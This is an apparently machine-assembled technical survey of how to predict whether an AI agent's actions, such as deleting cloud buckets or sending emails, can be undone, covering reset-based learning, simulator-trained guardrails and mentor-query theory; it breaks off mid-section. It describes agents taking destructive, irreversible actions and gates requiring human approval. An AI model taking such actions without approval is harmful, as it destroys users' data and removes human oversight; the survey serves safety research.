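# Learning to predict irreversible actions without resets, simulators or safe failures to learn from

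## What makes an action irreversible, and what would an estimator have to predict?

Software agents built on language models edit files, change database records, send messages and spend money for the people who run them. They can undo some of these actions but not others. A *reversibility estimator* is a procedure, learned from data or written by hand, that scores how likely it is that someone could undo a proposed action in a given situation. A *gate* is a rule that stops the action, or asks a person, when the score crosses a threshold.

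Most methods for learning such an estimator rely on a *reset*, in which someone outside the environment restores it to a starting state, whatever the agent has done. This is possible in a game or simulator, but not in a *live environment* such as an office, where actions have real effects on files, accounts and clients, and no outside party can put everything back.

An agent in such an office can rename a file or move a file to a bin that the provider empties after 30 days. It can delete a storage bucket, a named container for files at a cloud provider. The bucket's versioning, a setting that keeps old copies of each file, may be on or off. The agent can also email a client.

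### The degree of reversibility

A *state* is a full description of the relevant part of the world at one moment. For the office agent, it includes the name, location and contents of every file, who may open it, and what has arrived in each mailbox. An *action* takes the world from one state to the next, and the outcome may be partly random. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions produced when an agent follows a policy.

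Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the *degree of reversibility* of an action a in a state s as

φ(s, a) = sup_π P_π( s_k = s for some k > t | s_t = s, a_t = a )

Suppose an agent in state s at time t takes action a and then follows a policy π. P_π is the probability that its trajectory returns to s at some later time k. The action's reversibility, φ(s, a), is the supremum (sup) of P_π over all policies, which is the highest probability that any policy can reach or approach. An action is reversible if φ = 1 and irreversible if φ = 0. The K-step version, φ_K(s, a), counts only returns within K steps, so k runs from t + 1 to t + K.

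In a deterministic world, φ is 0 or 1 for every action. Grinsztajn and colleagues give an example from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a warehouse keeper pushes boxes around a grid. One push puts a box against a wall and looks final, but the player can undo it with a detour of at least 17 moves, so it is irreversible with K = 10 and reversible with K = 20. When outcomes depend on chance, φ can also fall between 0 and 1. Suppose the office agent has removed something that only the IT desk can restore, and the desk succeeds seven times out of ten. If no better route exists, φ is 0.7.

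An agent that never writes to the IT desk will never get its file back, so its own probability of return, φ_π, is 0, even though φ is still 0.7. Recorded data comes from a particular way of choosing actions, the *behaviour policy*, so a log is direct evidence about φ_π, which is at most as high as φ. Grinsztajn and colleagues still work from logs, using *precedence*, the probability that one state comes before another in a recorded sequence that contains both.

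Planning research has a definition of reversibility that doesn't use probabilities. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, call an action weakly reversible if every possible outcome leaves at least one path back, and strongly reversible if some policy is sure to get back eventually. They also measure the cost of getting back. In their example of a shopping agent, every step costs 1 except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. At best, undoing an order costs 3 if the parcel has not shipped (cancel, search, put the item back in the cart) and 12 if it has. But the item may become unavailable at each attempt to put it back in the cart, so the worst-case cost has no upper limit. If each attempt has some fixed chance of success, φ for placing the order is 1 however much it might cost to undo, which is a good reason to prefer φ_K,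 or a budget, to plain φ.

### An actor, a time limit and a boundary

In a live environment, an *irreversible action* is one after which no available sequence of further actions restores the earlier state. Whether an action is irreversible depends on which actions are available to the actor, how long the repair may take and what the state includes, so nobody can compute φ until these are settled.

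According to Google's *Recover deleted files and folders for Drive users*, Google Drive deletes a file after 30 days in the trash, and an administrator then has 25 more days to restore it. Forty days after the file goes into the trash, an agent with an administrator's rights can still recover it, but an agent with an ordinary user's rights cannot. By day 60 neither can, unless there is a separate archive.

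The formula does not fully account for time. φ for moving the file to the bin is 1 because the best policy would take it out at once. People usually notice a mistake later, so an estimator meant for them has to treat the delay as part of the action. "Move the file to the bin and leave it for 40 days" has a different φ from "move the file to the bin". The repair takes time too, since Google allows several days for data to reappear after an administrator restores it.

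Whether an action is irreversible depends just as much on what the state includes. After that restore, the user has to share the file again before colleagues can open it, so if access rights are part of the state, the restore alone does not return the system to its earlier state. The administrator also cannot restore just one file, because everything the user removed in the chosen date range comes back together. If the state included the clock and every log entry, it would never recur and every action would be irreversible, so someone has to decide what to leave out.

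Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the actor must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. Under the second condition, a file that only the IT desk can recover does not count as restorable by the agent. They also tested some undo procedures. In Git, a program that tracks versions of files, they checked whether the documented undo for a commit restored the latest commit, the staged changes, the working files and the markers of an unfinished merge. It ordinarily restored all of these, but it lost the merge markers when a merge was pending.

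Returning to the old state can even be the wrong goal. In another of their tests, a second writer edited a text file after the agent had, and the experimenters then restored the copy from before the agent's edit. In all eight cases, the file matched its earlier state exactly, which the formula counts as a perfect return, but the second writer's work was lost. When the two edits were in separate paragraphs, a merge that compared both sets of changes with the saved copy removed the agent's edit and kept the second writer's. When both edits touched the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. For shared files, then, the estimator should predict whether the agent's own effect can be removed without losing other people's later work.

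A definition of irreversibility should leave the agent's memory out of the state. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates an agent's context, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the world, which it can restore only in part. Claims about "rollback" often fail to distinguish the two. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and that count includes both repairing stored facts and undoing payments and deletions.

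### What decides each case

Renaming a file is easy to undo. The agent needs a record of the old name and permission to restore it. This can still fail if a colleague has since given the old name to another file, and restoring the name doesn't undo the crash of a nightly job that looked for the file in the meantime.

The bucket is easy to misjudge because versioning protects against the deletion of single files but not of the whole bucket. On S3, the storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), a simple delete in a versioned bucket only adds a marker, and the file itself stays, according to AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket*. Users can delete only an empty bucket, so the agent must empty it first. A reply in the AWS forum thread *s3 bucket delete marker policy not working* points out that the "empty" function permanently deletes every version of every object.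 AWS's *Deleting a general purpose bucket* also warns that AWS cannot restore a deleted bucket.

Whether the data can be recovered depends on how the agent's tool empties the bucket. If it uses simple deletes on a versioned bucket, the old versions remain, so the bucket does not count as empty, the attempt to delete it fails, and everything is still recoverable. If it uses the "empty" function, versioning does not protect the data, which can be recovered only if a copy exists elsewhere. The same is true for either method when versioning is off. Another customer may also take the bucket's name, and AWS warns that log data meant for the old bucket could then arrive in the new one.

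The same action may be reversible for a week at another provider. Google Cloud's *soft delete* keeps deleted objects and buckets for seven days by default, and the owner can extend this to 90 days or switch it off. Restoring a bucket from the command line brings it back empty, and the owner has to restore the objects in a second operation. If someone has created a bucket with the same name in the meantime, Google Cloud will not restore the old one until the name is free.

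Whether sending the email can be reversed depends on its delivery. Once the client has read it, φ is 0 for every actor, because deleting the stored copy does not change what the client knows.

An estimator that receives only the name of a tool cannot put an action in the right reversibility bucket. Waghmare and Sufi found the same with closing a browser tab. Reopening the tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in their Chromium and Firefox tests but not in Safari, and it did not recover unsaved text from a rich editor in any of the three. Their set-ups differed in more than the browser, so the result is weak evidence about browsers, but it does show that "close tab" has no single degree of reversibility.

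### Harm and compensation

φ does not measure harm. Sending the right email to the right client is irreversible and harmless, and it may be what the office pays the agent to do. Grinsztajn and colleagues remark that irreversibility can be good, when it removes a risk permanently. The reverse also happens: an agent can take a website offline for an afternoon and then restore every setting, and the people who needed the site that afternoon are no better off for it. A gate that stopped every irreversible action would keep the office agent from writing to clients at all, so it needs a separate judgement of severity.

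*Compensation* is an action, such as a refund, that offsets an effect without restoring the earlier state. Zhai and colleagues' examples are sending a correction after a mistaken email and cancelling a ticket for a fee. They trace the idea to the "saga" pattern in 1980s database research. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes an interface for supervising agents. Its rollback screen marks the effects that the system cannot compensate, so that users do not mistake a partial repair for a complete one.

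Several groups have built this distinction into declared classes of reversibility, and some put it on a single scale. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, score each tool between 0 and 1. An exact inverse is weighted by the human annotator's confidence in it, a compensation loses a further share for what it leaves behind, and an external side effect gets 0. They say that the score measures recoverability, not overall safety. The scale is convenient for a gate, but it merges confidence in the reversal with the loss that remains after it. An exact undo scores 0.8 if the annotator is 80 percent confident in it, and so does a fully trusted refund with a loss weight of 0.2. Someone approving the action would want to know which of the two it is. It seems better to use φ only for restoration and to report any available compensation separately, along with the loss it leaves.

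### The two errors, and the examples nobody may collect

A *missed irreversible action* is an irreversible action that the estimator scored as reversible, so the gate might allow the deletion of a storage bucket without a person's approval. A *false alarm* is a reversible action that the estimator scored as irreversible, so a person might have to approve renaming a file. Moving the gate's threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other.

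Irreversible actions are probably rare, which makes simple accuracy a nearly useless measure of an estimator. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 actions that agents took through the company's public interface, of which 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure is rough because Anthropic's own model Claude labelled the actions, and the researchers could not inspect the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons. If it is accurate, an estimator that scored every action as reversible would be right 99.2 percent of the time but miss every irreversible action. An estimator that caught every irreversible action but also flagged 5 percent of the reversible ones would raise about 50 false alarms per 1,000 actions to catch 8.

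To do better, an estimator needs both positive and negative examples. A *positive example* is a recorded case in which somebody undid the action, and one is enough to prove that the action could be undone in that situation. A *negative example* is a recorded case in which the action was impossible to undo. Negative examples are harder to get because φ ranges over all policies, so a failed attempt proves only that one way of undoing the action didn't work. For example, an administrator may still be able to recover a file that a user cannot find. Somebody also has to lose something to produce a negative example.

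In a simulator, an agent can delete ten thousand storage buckets under every combination of settings and learn from each deletion. In a real office, the most instructive trial would be to delete a bucket that has versioning on and no copy elsewhere, using a tool that removes every version first. The versioning setting suggests that the deletion can be undone, but here it would permanently destroy the data, so the company can't run the trial even once.

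## How do estimators learn when every trial can be reset?

The most direct way to find out whether an action can be undone is to take it and then try to undo it. Several methods of *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, use these attempts as training data.

### A fixed reverse for every action

*Intrinsic Robot Safety through Reversibility of Actions* (Gavšin, 2011) reprints an experiment that Gavšin, Kruusmaa and Eppendahl published in 2007. They put a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot about 7 cm across with eight proximity sensors, in a small walled box. They gave it a set of movements, such as a short step forward or a turn to the left, and specified in advance which movement reverses which. The robot then repeatedly made a movement, reversed it, and made a random movement to get somewhere new. After each reversal, the program stored the starting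 state, the movement, and the distance between the sensor readings before the movement and after its reverse.

Suppose the robot stands 8 units from a light object. It drives forward 10 units, pushing the object 2 units, and then backs up 10. Its wheel counters return to their old values, but the front sensor now reads 10 instead of 8, so the program records a failed reversal. To score a new action, the program looks up the stored case with the same movement and the most similar starting state. If the reversal failed in that case, it predicts a collision.

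Kruusmaa and colleagues compared this method with a standard reinforcement learner that received a penalty for every collision. When the robot could only drive back and forth, both methods predicted about 80 percent of outcomes correctly within 200 to 300 steps. When it could also turn, both levelled off after roughly 2,000 steps. The first method learned to predict collisions without any signal identifying them.

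The robot's wheels sometimes got stuck on the uneven floor. While the robot was stuck, it stayed where it started, so every action looked reversible. An office agent could make the same mistake if its delete command failed without an error message. The file would still be there after the "undo", and the program would record the undo as successful.

A fixed reverse action also tests only one way to undo a move. Kruusmaa and colleagues point out that, after pushing an object, the robot could drive around it and push it back to its old place.

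Nobody reset this robot between trials. It didn't need a reset because it could back away from a collision and carry on.

### A second policy that learns the way back

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) replaces the fixed reverse with a second policy. A *forward policy* learns the task while a *reset policy* learns to return the environment to its starting state. The two take turns, and each can learn from the other's experience.

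The reset policy has a *value function*, Q_reset(s, a), which is the reset policy's expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and the reset policy then takes over. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the reset policy gets back and 0 otherwise, so Q_reset is the probability that it gets back. Q_reset resembles φ, but the destination is the start of the task, which may not be the state just before the action. Like φ_π, it describes a single policy.

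In the paper's simulated robot tasks, the reset reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the robot gets closer to its starting condition. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.99. A policy that received 0.8 at every step would therefore have a value of 0.8 / (1 − 0.99) = 80, out of a maximum of 100.

Before the forward policy takes each action, the program compares Q_reset(s, a) with a threshold, Q_min. If the value is lower, the program withholds the action and hands control to the reset policy. This *early abort* is a gate that uses the value function Q_reset as its reversibility estimator.

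The value function can be badly wrong about states the agent has never visited. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore train an *ensemble*, usually of 20 value functions that start from different random settings, and compare their scores. Suppose three of them score an action at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the threshold is 0.4. A pessimistic rule aborts the action because one score is below the threshold. A rule that uses the average, 0.53, allows it, as does an optimistic rule, which aborts only when every score is too low.

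In a small grid world, only the optimistic rule explored efficiently, and the other two failed to solve the task when the threshold was high. The choice of rule made little difference in the simulated robot tasks, although a single value function failed to learn the pushing task. An optimistic rule suits a simulator, where a mistake only requires a reset. In a live environment, it would allow an irreversible action whenever one of the 20 value functions scored it too high.

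If the reset policy fails in N consecutive attempts, the program treats the state as irreversible and requests a *hard reset*. Outside a simulator, a person then has to put things back. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that N failures do not prove irreversibility.

The method reduced hard resets considerably:

- In the grid world, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut them by 78 percent, and the agent needed no more steps to solve the task.
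- In a task where a robot arm pushes a puck and can knock it out of reach, raising Q_min to 80 cut them by 33 percent with almost the same reward.
- With one reset attempt, the pushing task needed 64 percent fewer hard resets than training that resets after every episode. Four attempts reduced the number by another factor of 2.5, to about 14 percent of the usual count, and cost less than a quarter of the reward.
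- For a simulated "cheetah" that runs along a cliff, extra attempts brought hard resets close to zero with no loss of reward. The paper also credits a threshold of 10 with preventing 69 percent of "early aborts" here, apparently meaning hard resets.

All of these experiments ran in simulation, and the agents still needed some failures to learn from. Eysenbach and colleagues write that an agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and experienced a manual reset. An office agent trained this way would have to delete some storage buckets before it learned to avoid deleting them. Their method also counts every hard reset as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

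### A running average of returns

In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) use no reset policy and instead observe whether the agent comes back. They present this as a simpler alternative to Grinsztajn and colleagues' precedence estimator.

Each time the agent takes action a in state s, the program puts the pair in a queue with a deadline K steps later. If the agent returns to s by then, the pair gets the label y = 1, and otherwise y = 0. The program keeps a table of estimates Φ(s, a) and updates the entry:

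Φ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Φ(s, a) + α y

One of the paper's experiments uses K = 2, a learning rate α of 0.01 and a starting estimate of 0.1. If the agent steps right and returns in time, y = 1 and the new estimate is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.109. If it doesn't return in time, the estimate drops to 0.099. Starting from 0.1, it takes 59 returns in a row for Φ to pass 0.5.

For a live environment, the number of failures needed to lower a high estimate matters more. In another experiment, Φ started at 0.8, and it would take 47 failures in a row to bring it below 0.5. An office agent with these settings would have to delete 47 buckets before it rated the deletion as more likely irreversible than not. A higher learning rate would reduce that number, but would also make the estimate jump after every chance result.

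With enough visits, Φ approaches the probability that this agent, behaving as it usually does, returns within K steps. This is φ_π with a time limit. If an agent walks steadily towards its goal, Φ therefore falls towards 0 even for steps it could easily reverse.

The method has a separate *rollback* rule. After each action, the program adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the new state. If the sum is at or below three times the action's current value, the program returns the agent to its previous state. Values in these tasks are usually negative. For an action valued at −10, the threshold is −30, so a penalty of 100 triggers a rollback. The rollback happens only after the agent has taken the action and its result is known.

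Sorstkins and colleagues tested the method for 100,000 episodes in each of two standard toy problems. In CliffWalking, an agent crosses a 4-by-12 grid beside a cliff. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, which returns it to the start. In Taxi, the agent carries a passenger across a 5-by-5 grid and loses 10 points for each illegal pick-up or drop-off. The table compares ordinary reinforcement learning with the full method and with two versions that each use only one of its parts.

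| Version | CliffWalking: mean reward | CliffWalking: falls per episode | Taxi: mean reward | Taxi: illegal actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | −399.8 | 2.209 | −1,652.9 | 110.2 |
| Full method | −179.8 | 0.004 | −567.1 | 0.07 |
| Rollback only | −174.9 | 0.004 | −551.8 | 0.03 |
| Penalty for low Φ only | −427.5 | 2.378 | −1,686.1 | 111.8 |

Rollback alone did slightly better than the full method, and the reversibility estimate alone did slightly worse than ordinary learning, so the full method's success is not evidence that Φ is a useful estimator. Sorstkins and colleagues attribute the estimate's weak result to the many harmless loops and resets in these problems, which distort Φ. Penalising useful steps because the agent has no reason to reverse them probably also hurts performance.

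The agents seem to have kept making mistakes. In Taxi, the full method used 111.5 rollbacks per episode, almost exactly the number of illegal actions under ordinary learning, probably because the agent kept trying illegal actions and the program kept cancelling them. A live environment has no such way to cancel an action, and Sorstkins and colleagues say that restoring the previous state can be difficult in real systems.

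In CliffWalking, a fall returns the agent to the start, so an agent that fell from a square near the start can walk back to that square in a few moves. If K is large enough, the fall counts as reversible.

### Simulators for language-model agents

Recent training of language-model agents uses richer simulators, but it still relies on failures that cost nothing. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, train a guardrail called ReGuard, which checks each action that an agent proposes and substitutes a safer one when necessary. They begin with a *failure margin* ℓ(s), which measures how far state s is from failure. For a car this is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and for a shopping agent it is the budget minus the total in the cart. The value of a situation is

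V(z) = max_π min_t ℓ(s_t)

where z encodes the text that the agent has seen so far. For each policy π, the formula takes the smallest margin at any future time t, and then it picks the policy for which this worst moment is least bad. If V is negative, no policy can avoid failure. Like φ, V depends on the best policy available, but it measures whether the agent can stay out of trouble, while φ measures whether it can return.

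One of the paper's shopping examples shows how an agent can pass a point of no return without noticing. The cart holds seven items worth $469.89, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove only five items before checkout. An unprotected agent removes the items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47, in that order. After the second removal it could still succeed. After the third it can't, because even removing the two most expensive remaining items would leave $50.99 in the cart, 99 cents over budget. The agent removes the wrong items again and finishes at $118.98.

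Pandya and colleagues train their guardrail, ReGuard, on the simulated consequences of whole sequences of actions. In the driving simulator, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3 percent of runs, compared with 39.5 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no special training. A guardrail with direct access to the simulator's true state did so in 85.2 percent. In the shopping simulator, ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, but so did GPT-4o without special training, so this test provides little evidence about the benefit of training.

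ReGuard was much better at recognising safe actions than dangerous ones. It correctly approved 99 percent of the driving actions from which its recovery policy could keep the car safe, but caught only 56 percent of those from which the recovery failed, even though it could crash as often as needed during training. Pandya and colleagues list the need for a simulator with reliable outcome signals as a limitation, and say that many areas of agent work do not yet have one.

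*PERMANENCE*, a small project, comes closer to the office agent. It has its own simulators of a file system, a Git repository and a database. A language model has to predict how recoverable an action is before taking it, on a scale where R5 means permanent loss. The simulator computes the correct answer from its own state. Deleting a folder is R4 if a backup exists, and R5 if there is no backup, Git does not track the folder and the trash is off. Deleting a database table is R4 with an earlier snapshot and R5 without one.

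Its developers report 1,200 training episodes and correct answers in all 24 of the held-out scenarios they count as valid. Nobody else appears to have confirmed this, and the sample is small. Even if the scenarios were independent, 24 correct answers would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 12 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Success in the simulator also shows only that the model has learned the rules the developers wrote. If they wrongly assumed that versioning protects a bucket from the "empty" function, the model would learn that mistake.

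*SafeAct-Env* (Chauhan and Patel, 2026) hides the risk labels from the agent and includes actions with misleading names, such as "Optimize table storage", which corrupts the table. If the agent chooses an irreversible action without first asking a person, the simulator blocks the action and ends the episode with a reward of −1. The agent can then start again with the database intact, having learned that the name was misleading.

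### What the reset supplies

With resets, or a simulator that allows them, these methods get a label for each failure, can continue afterwards, and can visit many different states.

The label is the easiest to keep in a live environment, but it becomes less reliable. Kruusmaa and colleagues' robot can still compare its sensor readings before and after a reversal. *Learning to Undo* can record a 0 when the deadline passes, but this shows only that the agent did not return. *Leave no Trace* can count failed attempts if it can tell from imperfect observations whether it is back at the start. Pandya and colleagues' guardrail can read a bank balance after a real purchase, but in many other tasks it would have no reliable measure of failure. *PERMANENCE* loses its labels unless someone supplies a complete list of the backups, because its simulator derives the correct answer from that list.

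Without resets, none of these methods can continue after a serious failure. The Khepera could continue only because its collisions were harmless. In *Leave no Trace*, training stops at the first state from which the reset policy cannot return, because nobody is there to perform the hard reset. *Learning to Undo* loses its rollback step and therefore nearly all of its measured benefit. For the simulator-trained agents, starting a new episode does not undo the consequences of a real crash or deletion.

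Each method loses coverage in a different way. *Learning to Undo* needs many visits to the same state, which is feasible with the 500 states of Taxi but not in an office, where the exact combination of files, permissions and mailboxes may never recur. The Khepera found new situations by moving at random, but no company would let an agent act at random on its files. *Leave no Trace* keeps some coverage because its reset policy lets it practise repeatedly in states it can return from, but it loses the states it cannot return from, which contain the negative examples.

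ReGuard and *PERMANENCE* can finish training before they meet a real user, so they keep the coverage that their simulators provided. Their accuracy then depends on how well the simulator matches the real environment. Gavšin tested this by training a larger robot for 4,000 steps in simulation and then running it for 1,000 steps in a real enclosure. Its predictions were at first about 10 percent worse than in simulation, but after a little more learning they matched those of a robot trained only in the real enclosure. The robot could correct its errors because real collisions did little harm. If an office agent's simulator had the wrong rule for versioned buckets, the agent would have to delete a real bucket to make the equivalent correction.

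## Can irreversibility be learned at all if it is never observed?

An office agent can rename files for years without learning whether it could recover a deleted storage bucket. More renaming data would not help, because the data would be the same whether or not deleted buckets were recoverable.

### Two worlds with the same data

In world A, the agent can undo the deletion of a bucket. In world B, it can't. The worlds are otherwise identical, and the agent has never deleted a bucket in either. Let D be everything it has recorded so far. The probability of D is a product with two factors for each step: the probability that the agent chose its action, given what it had seen, and the probability that the environment responded as it did. The first factor is the same in both worlds because the agent had seen the same things. The second is the same because the worlds differ only in their response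 to a deletion, which never happened. So P(D | A) = P(D | B), and Bayes' rule gives

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)] = 1 × P(A) / P(B)

If the agent was 90 percent confident at the start that it could undo the deletion, it should still be 90 percent confident after renaming 10,000 files.

A cautious agent still has to know which action is the cautious one. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent with two actions. Action a earns a reward of 1 each time. Action b leads to a state where every later reward is 0, whatever the agent does. In a second environment, the two actions swap roles. An agent with no information about which environment it is in has no reason to prefer either action.

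Kosoy calls the zero-reward state a *trap* and measures the lost reward as *regret*, the gap between the agent's expected total reward and that of the best policy. Regret is *sublinear* if the average gap per step shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. Every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of the two environments.

Most guarantees in reinforcement learning avoid this result by assuming that there are no traps, or that someone resets the agent after each episode. Other guarantees measure regret only from the agent's current situation, so a trap adds no regret once the agent is in it. Kosoy notes that algorithms with such guarantees for broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring.

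The two-worlds argument fails if the worlds differ in something else the agent can observe. Suppose the agent believes that a provider that can restore deleted buckets will restore a deleted file 90 percent of the time, and that other providers will do so 30 percent of the time. One successful file restore then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the probability that the bucket can be restored from 50 to 75 percent. But the 90 and 30 percent figures are assumptions, and file restores alone can't test them. On Amazon's S3, the inference would be wrong, because single files can be recoverable when a deleted bucket is not.

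An agent must make some such assumption to learn without help. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) gives its learner part of the environment's structure in advance, and states that no safe algorithm could achieve sublinear regret without this knowledge. The main alternative to such an assumption is help from a teacher.

### Asking a mentor

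*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can consult a mentor. At each step the agent sees an input, such as a description of a file and a request, and either acts or asks. If it asks, it learns what the mentor would do and does that. Each action's payoff is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The agent never sees these payoffs.

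The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its payoffs at each step. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 at each step has a 90 percent chance of surviving 100 steps, but only a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000. Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut, Zhu and Russell want regret to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows. They also want the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question to approach zero.

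They assume *local generalization*: what the mentor would do for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x and μ is the payoff, then

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs and L is a constant.

Even with this assumption, the first theorem shows that worst-case regret approaches 1 for any algorithm whose rate of asking the mentor questions approaches zero. In the worst case, an agent that does not keep asking at a steady rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

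The proof divides the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, with the risk highest in the middle of the section and zero at its edges. Because both actions are safe at the edges, knowing which action is safe in one section gives no information about the next, so an agent that has asked no questions in a section can only guess which action is safe there.

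Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with L = 1. At least 9,000 sections get no question, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Each carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the chance of surviving them all is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000. The mentor is certain to survive. The number of sections has to grow faster than the number of questions, so that most sections get none, but more slowly than the number of steps, T, so that the small risks accumulate. With one section per step, even an agent that was always wrong would survive about 78 percent of the time.

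The second theorem is positive, but it requires the mentor's policy to belong to a sufficiently simple class. Suppose a mentor lets the agent delete any folder below a certain size, and the agent has to learn the limit. For a single folder, the answer could be yes or no, but for two folders of different sizes, no such mentor would let the agent delete only the larger one. The *VC dimension* of a class of policies is the size of the largest set of inputs for which every pattern of answers is possible, so here it is 1. In the negative example, any pattern across the sections is possible, and the VC dimension grows without limit.

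Regret and how often the agent asks questions both approach zero if the agent knows the class of policies, the class has finite VC dimension, and the inputs don't concentrate too heavily in a small region. If an adversary can choose the inputs freely, the theorem requires the class to have finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter condition that limits how many mistakes the adversary can force on a good learner.

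The algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies. It queries the mentor at random times and reduces the weight of candidates whose action differed from the mentor's. At other times it draws a policy from the list and takes the proposed action if the mentor has already chosen that action for a similar input. Otherwise it queries the mentor.

The agent can learn without a catastrophe ever occurring. In the proof, the weighted list limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the risk each one adds, because of local generalization. With one input feature and a million steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds allow about 100 mistakes that each add a risk of 1 in 10,000. The total risk is about 1 percent, and the agent asks about 100,000 questions.

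### Actions that change what comes next

In that model, the agent and the mentor face the same inputs, and the only goal is to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends it to an agent whose actions determine its later states and which also has to earn rewards. The paper compares the agent with a mentor that starts in the same state and follows its own path. If the mentor reaches "Heaven", where the reward is 1 at every step, and the agent ends up in "Hell", where it is always 0, the agent's regret over T steps is nearly T.

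The agent can lose reward by reaching worse states than the mentor or by acting worse in the states it reaches, and their proof separates these two losses. A small departure from the mentor's path can reduce reward at every remaining step, so the bound multiplies the catastrophe regret by about T. The average loss per step still approaches zero because the catastrophe regret does. The result answers a question that Plaut, Zhu and Russell had left open, and Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues believe it is the first such guarantee for infinitely many states without resets.

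The number of questions is a serious practical obstacle. Over T steps, it grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of features that describe a state. With one feature and a million steps, again ignoring constants, the agent asks at about 3 percent of steps. With ten features it asks at more than half, and would need about 10^44 steps to bring that down to 1 percent. These are upper bounds, and Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues expect that past data would improve them considerably. They also list assumptions that an office would not meet, such as full observation of the state and a perfect measure of the distance between states.

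Kosoy reduces the number of questions by making a stronger assumption about the teacher. Her *advisor* never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It takes an action only if, under every hypothesis it still considers plausible, the advisor might take that action in the same state. Otherwise it lets the advisor act and updates its beliefs. An action that the advisor sometimes takes can't lead to a trap, so the agent needs only examples of safe actions. If the agent plans 16 times as far ahead, the bound on the number of actions it leaves to the advisor only doubles. The agent can also outperform the advisor by consistently choosing the best action, which the advisor may take only occasionally.

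None of these teachers labels actions as reversible or irreversible. A mentor who refuses to delete a bucket may know that nobody could restore it, or may think that the client still needs it. A mentor who sends emails is approving irreversible actions. The theorems therefore show how a gate could learn when to stop an action, which is a different task from learning φ. They also assume that the mentor always answers, and answers well, whereas people who label actions make mistakes.

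*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), a later paper, changes the mentor's role. Its agent has a very general Bayesian prior and hands control to a trusted mentor when it is uncertain. The agent's regret relative to the best available mentor is sublinear. Its own policy also does not trigger any given event with a short enough description until a mentor has triggered it. If deleting a bucket is such an event, the protection lasts only until a mentor first deletes one. The method has no computable version yet.

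*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor. The agent follows a baseline policy unless an input looks unfamiliar, in which case it does nothing. Expected regret is sublinear if the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The method avoids the two-worlds problem by assuming that inaction is safe. Inaction is usually safe in an office, but a file in a bin that empties after 30 days is lost if the agent does nothing.

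### Asking for a trial run

In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard and colleagues (2019) let the learner specify a policy and request a *rollout*, a record of what happens when that policy runs. The algorithm decides when to request one. In a large class of environments with irreversible actions, its regret grows with the square root of the number of steps it takes, while the total length of its rollouts grows only with the logarithm of that number. Going from a thousand steps to a million would roughly double the total rollout length.

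Plaut, Zhu and Russell object that the bounds depend on a parameter that roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. In the worst case, both the regret and the number of rollouts become linear in T.

Rollouts supply negative examples, which a mentor's advice does not, but getting them requires running the policy. If the policy deletes a storage bucket, it either destroys a real one or acts in a copy of the environment, and a faithful copy would be a simulator.

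### Assuming a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, use no teacher. Their agent explores only as long as it can probably get home. It has a belief β, a probability distribution over possible versions of the environment. It follows an exploration policy until someone recalls it at a random time, and then switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is *δ-safe* if some return policy π_r satisfies

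E_β [ P(the agent reaches its home state using π_r) ] ≥ δ

where E_β is the average over the environments that the agent considers possible.

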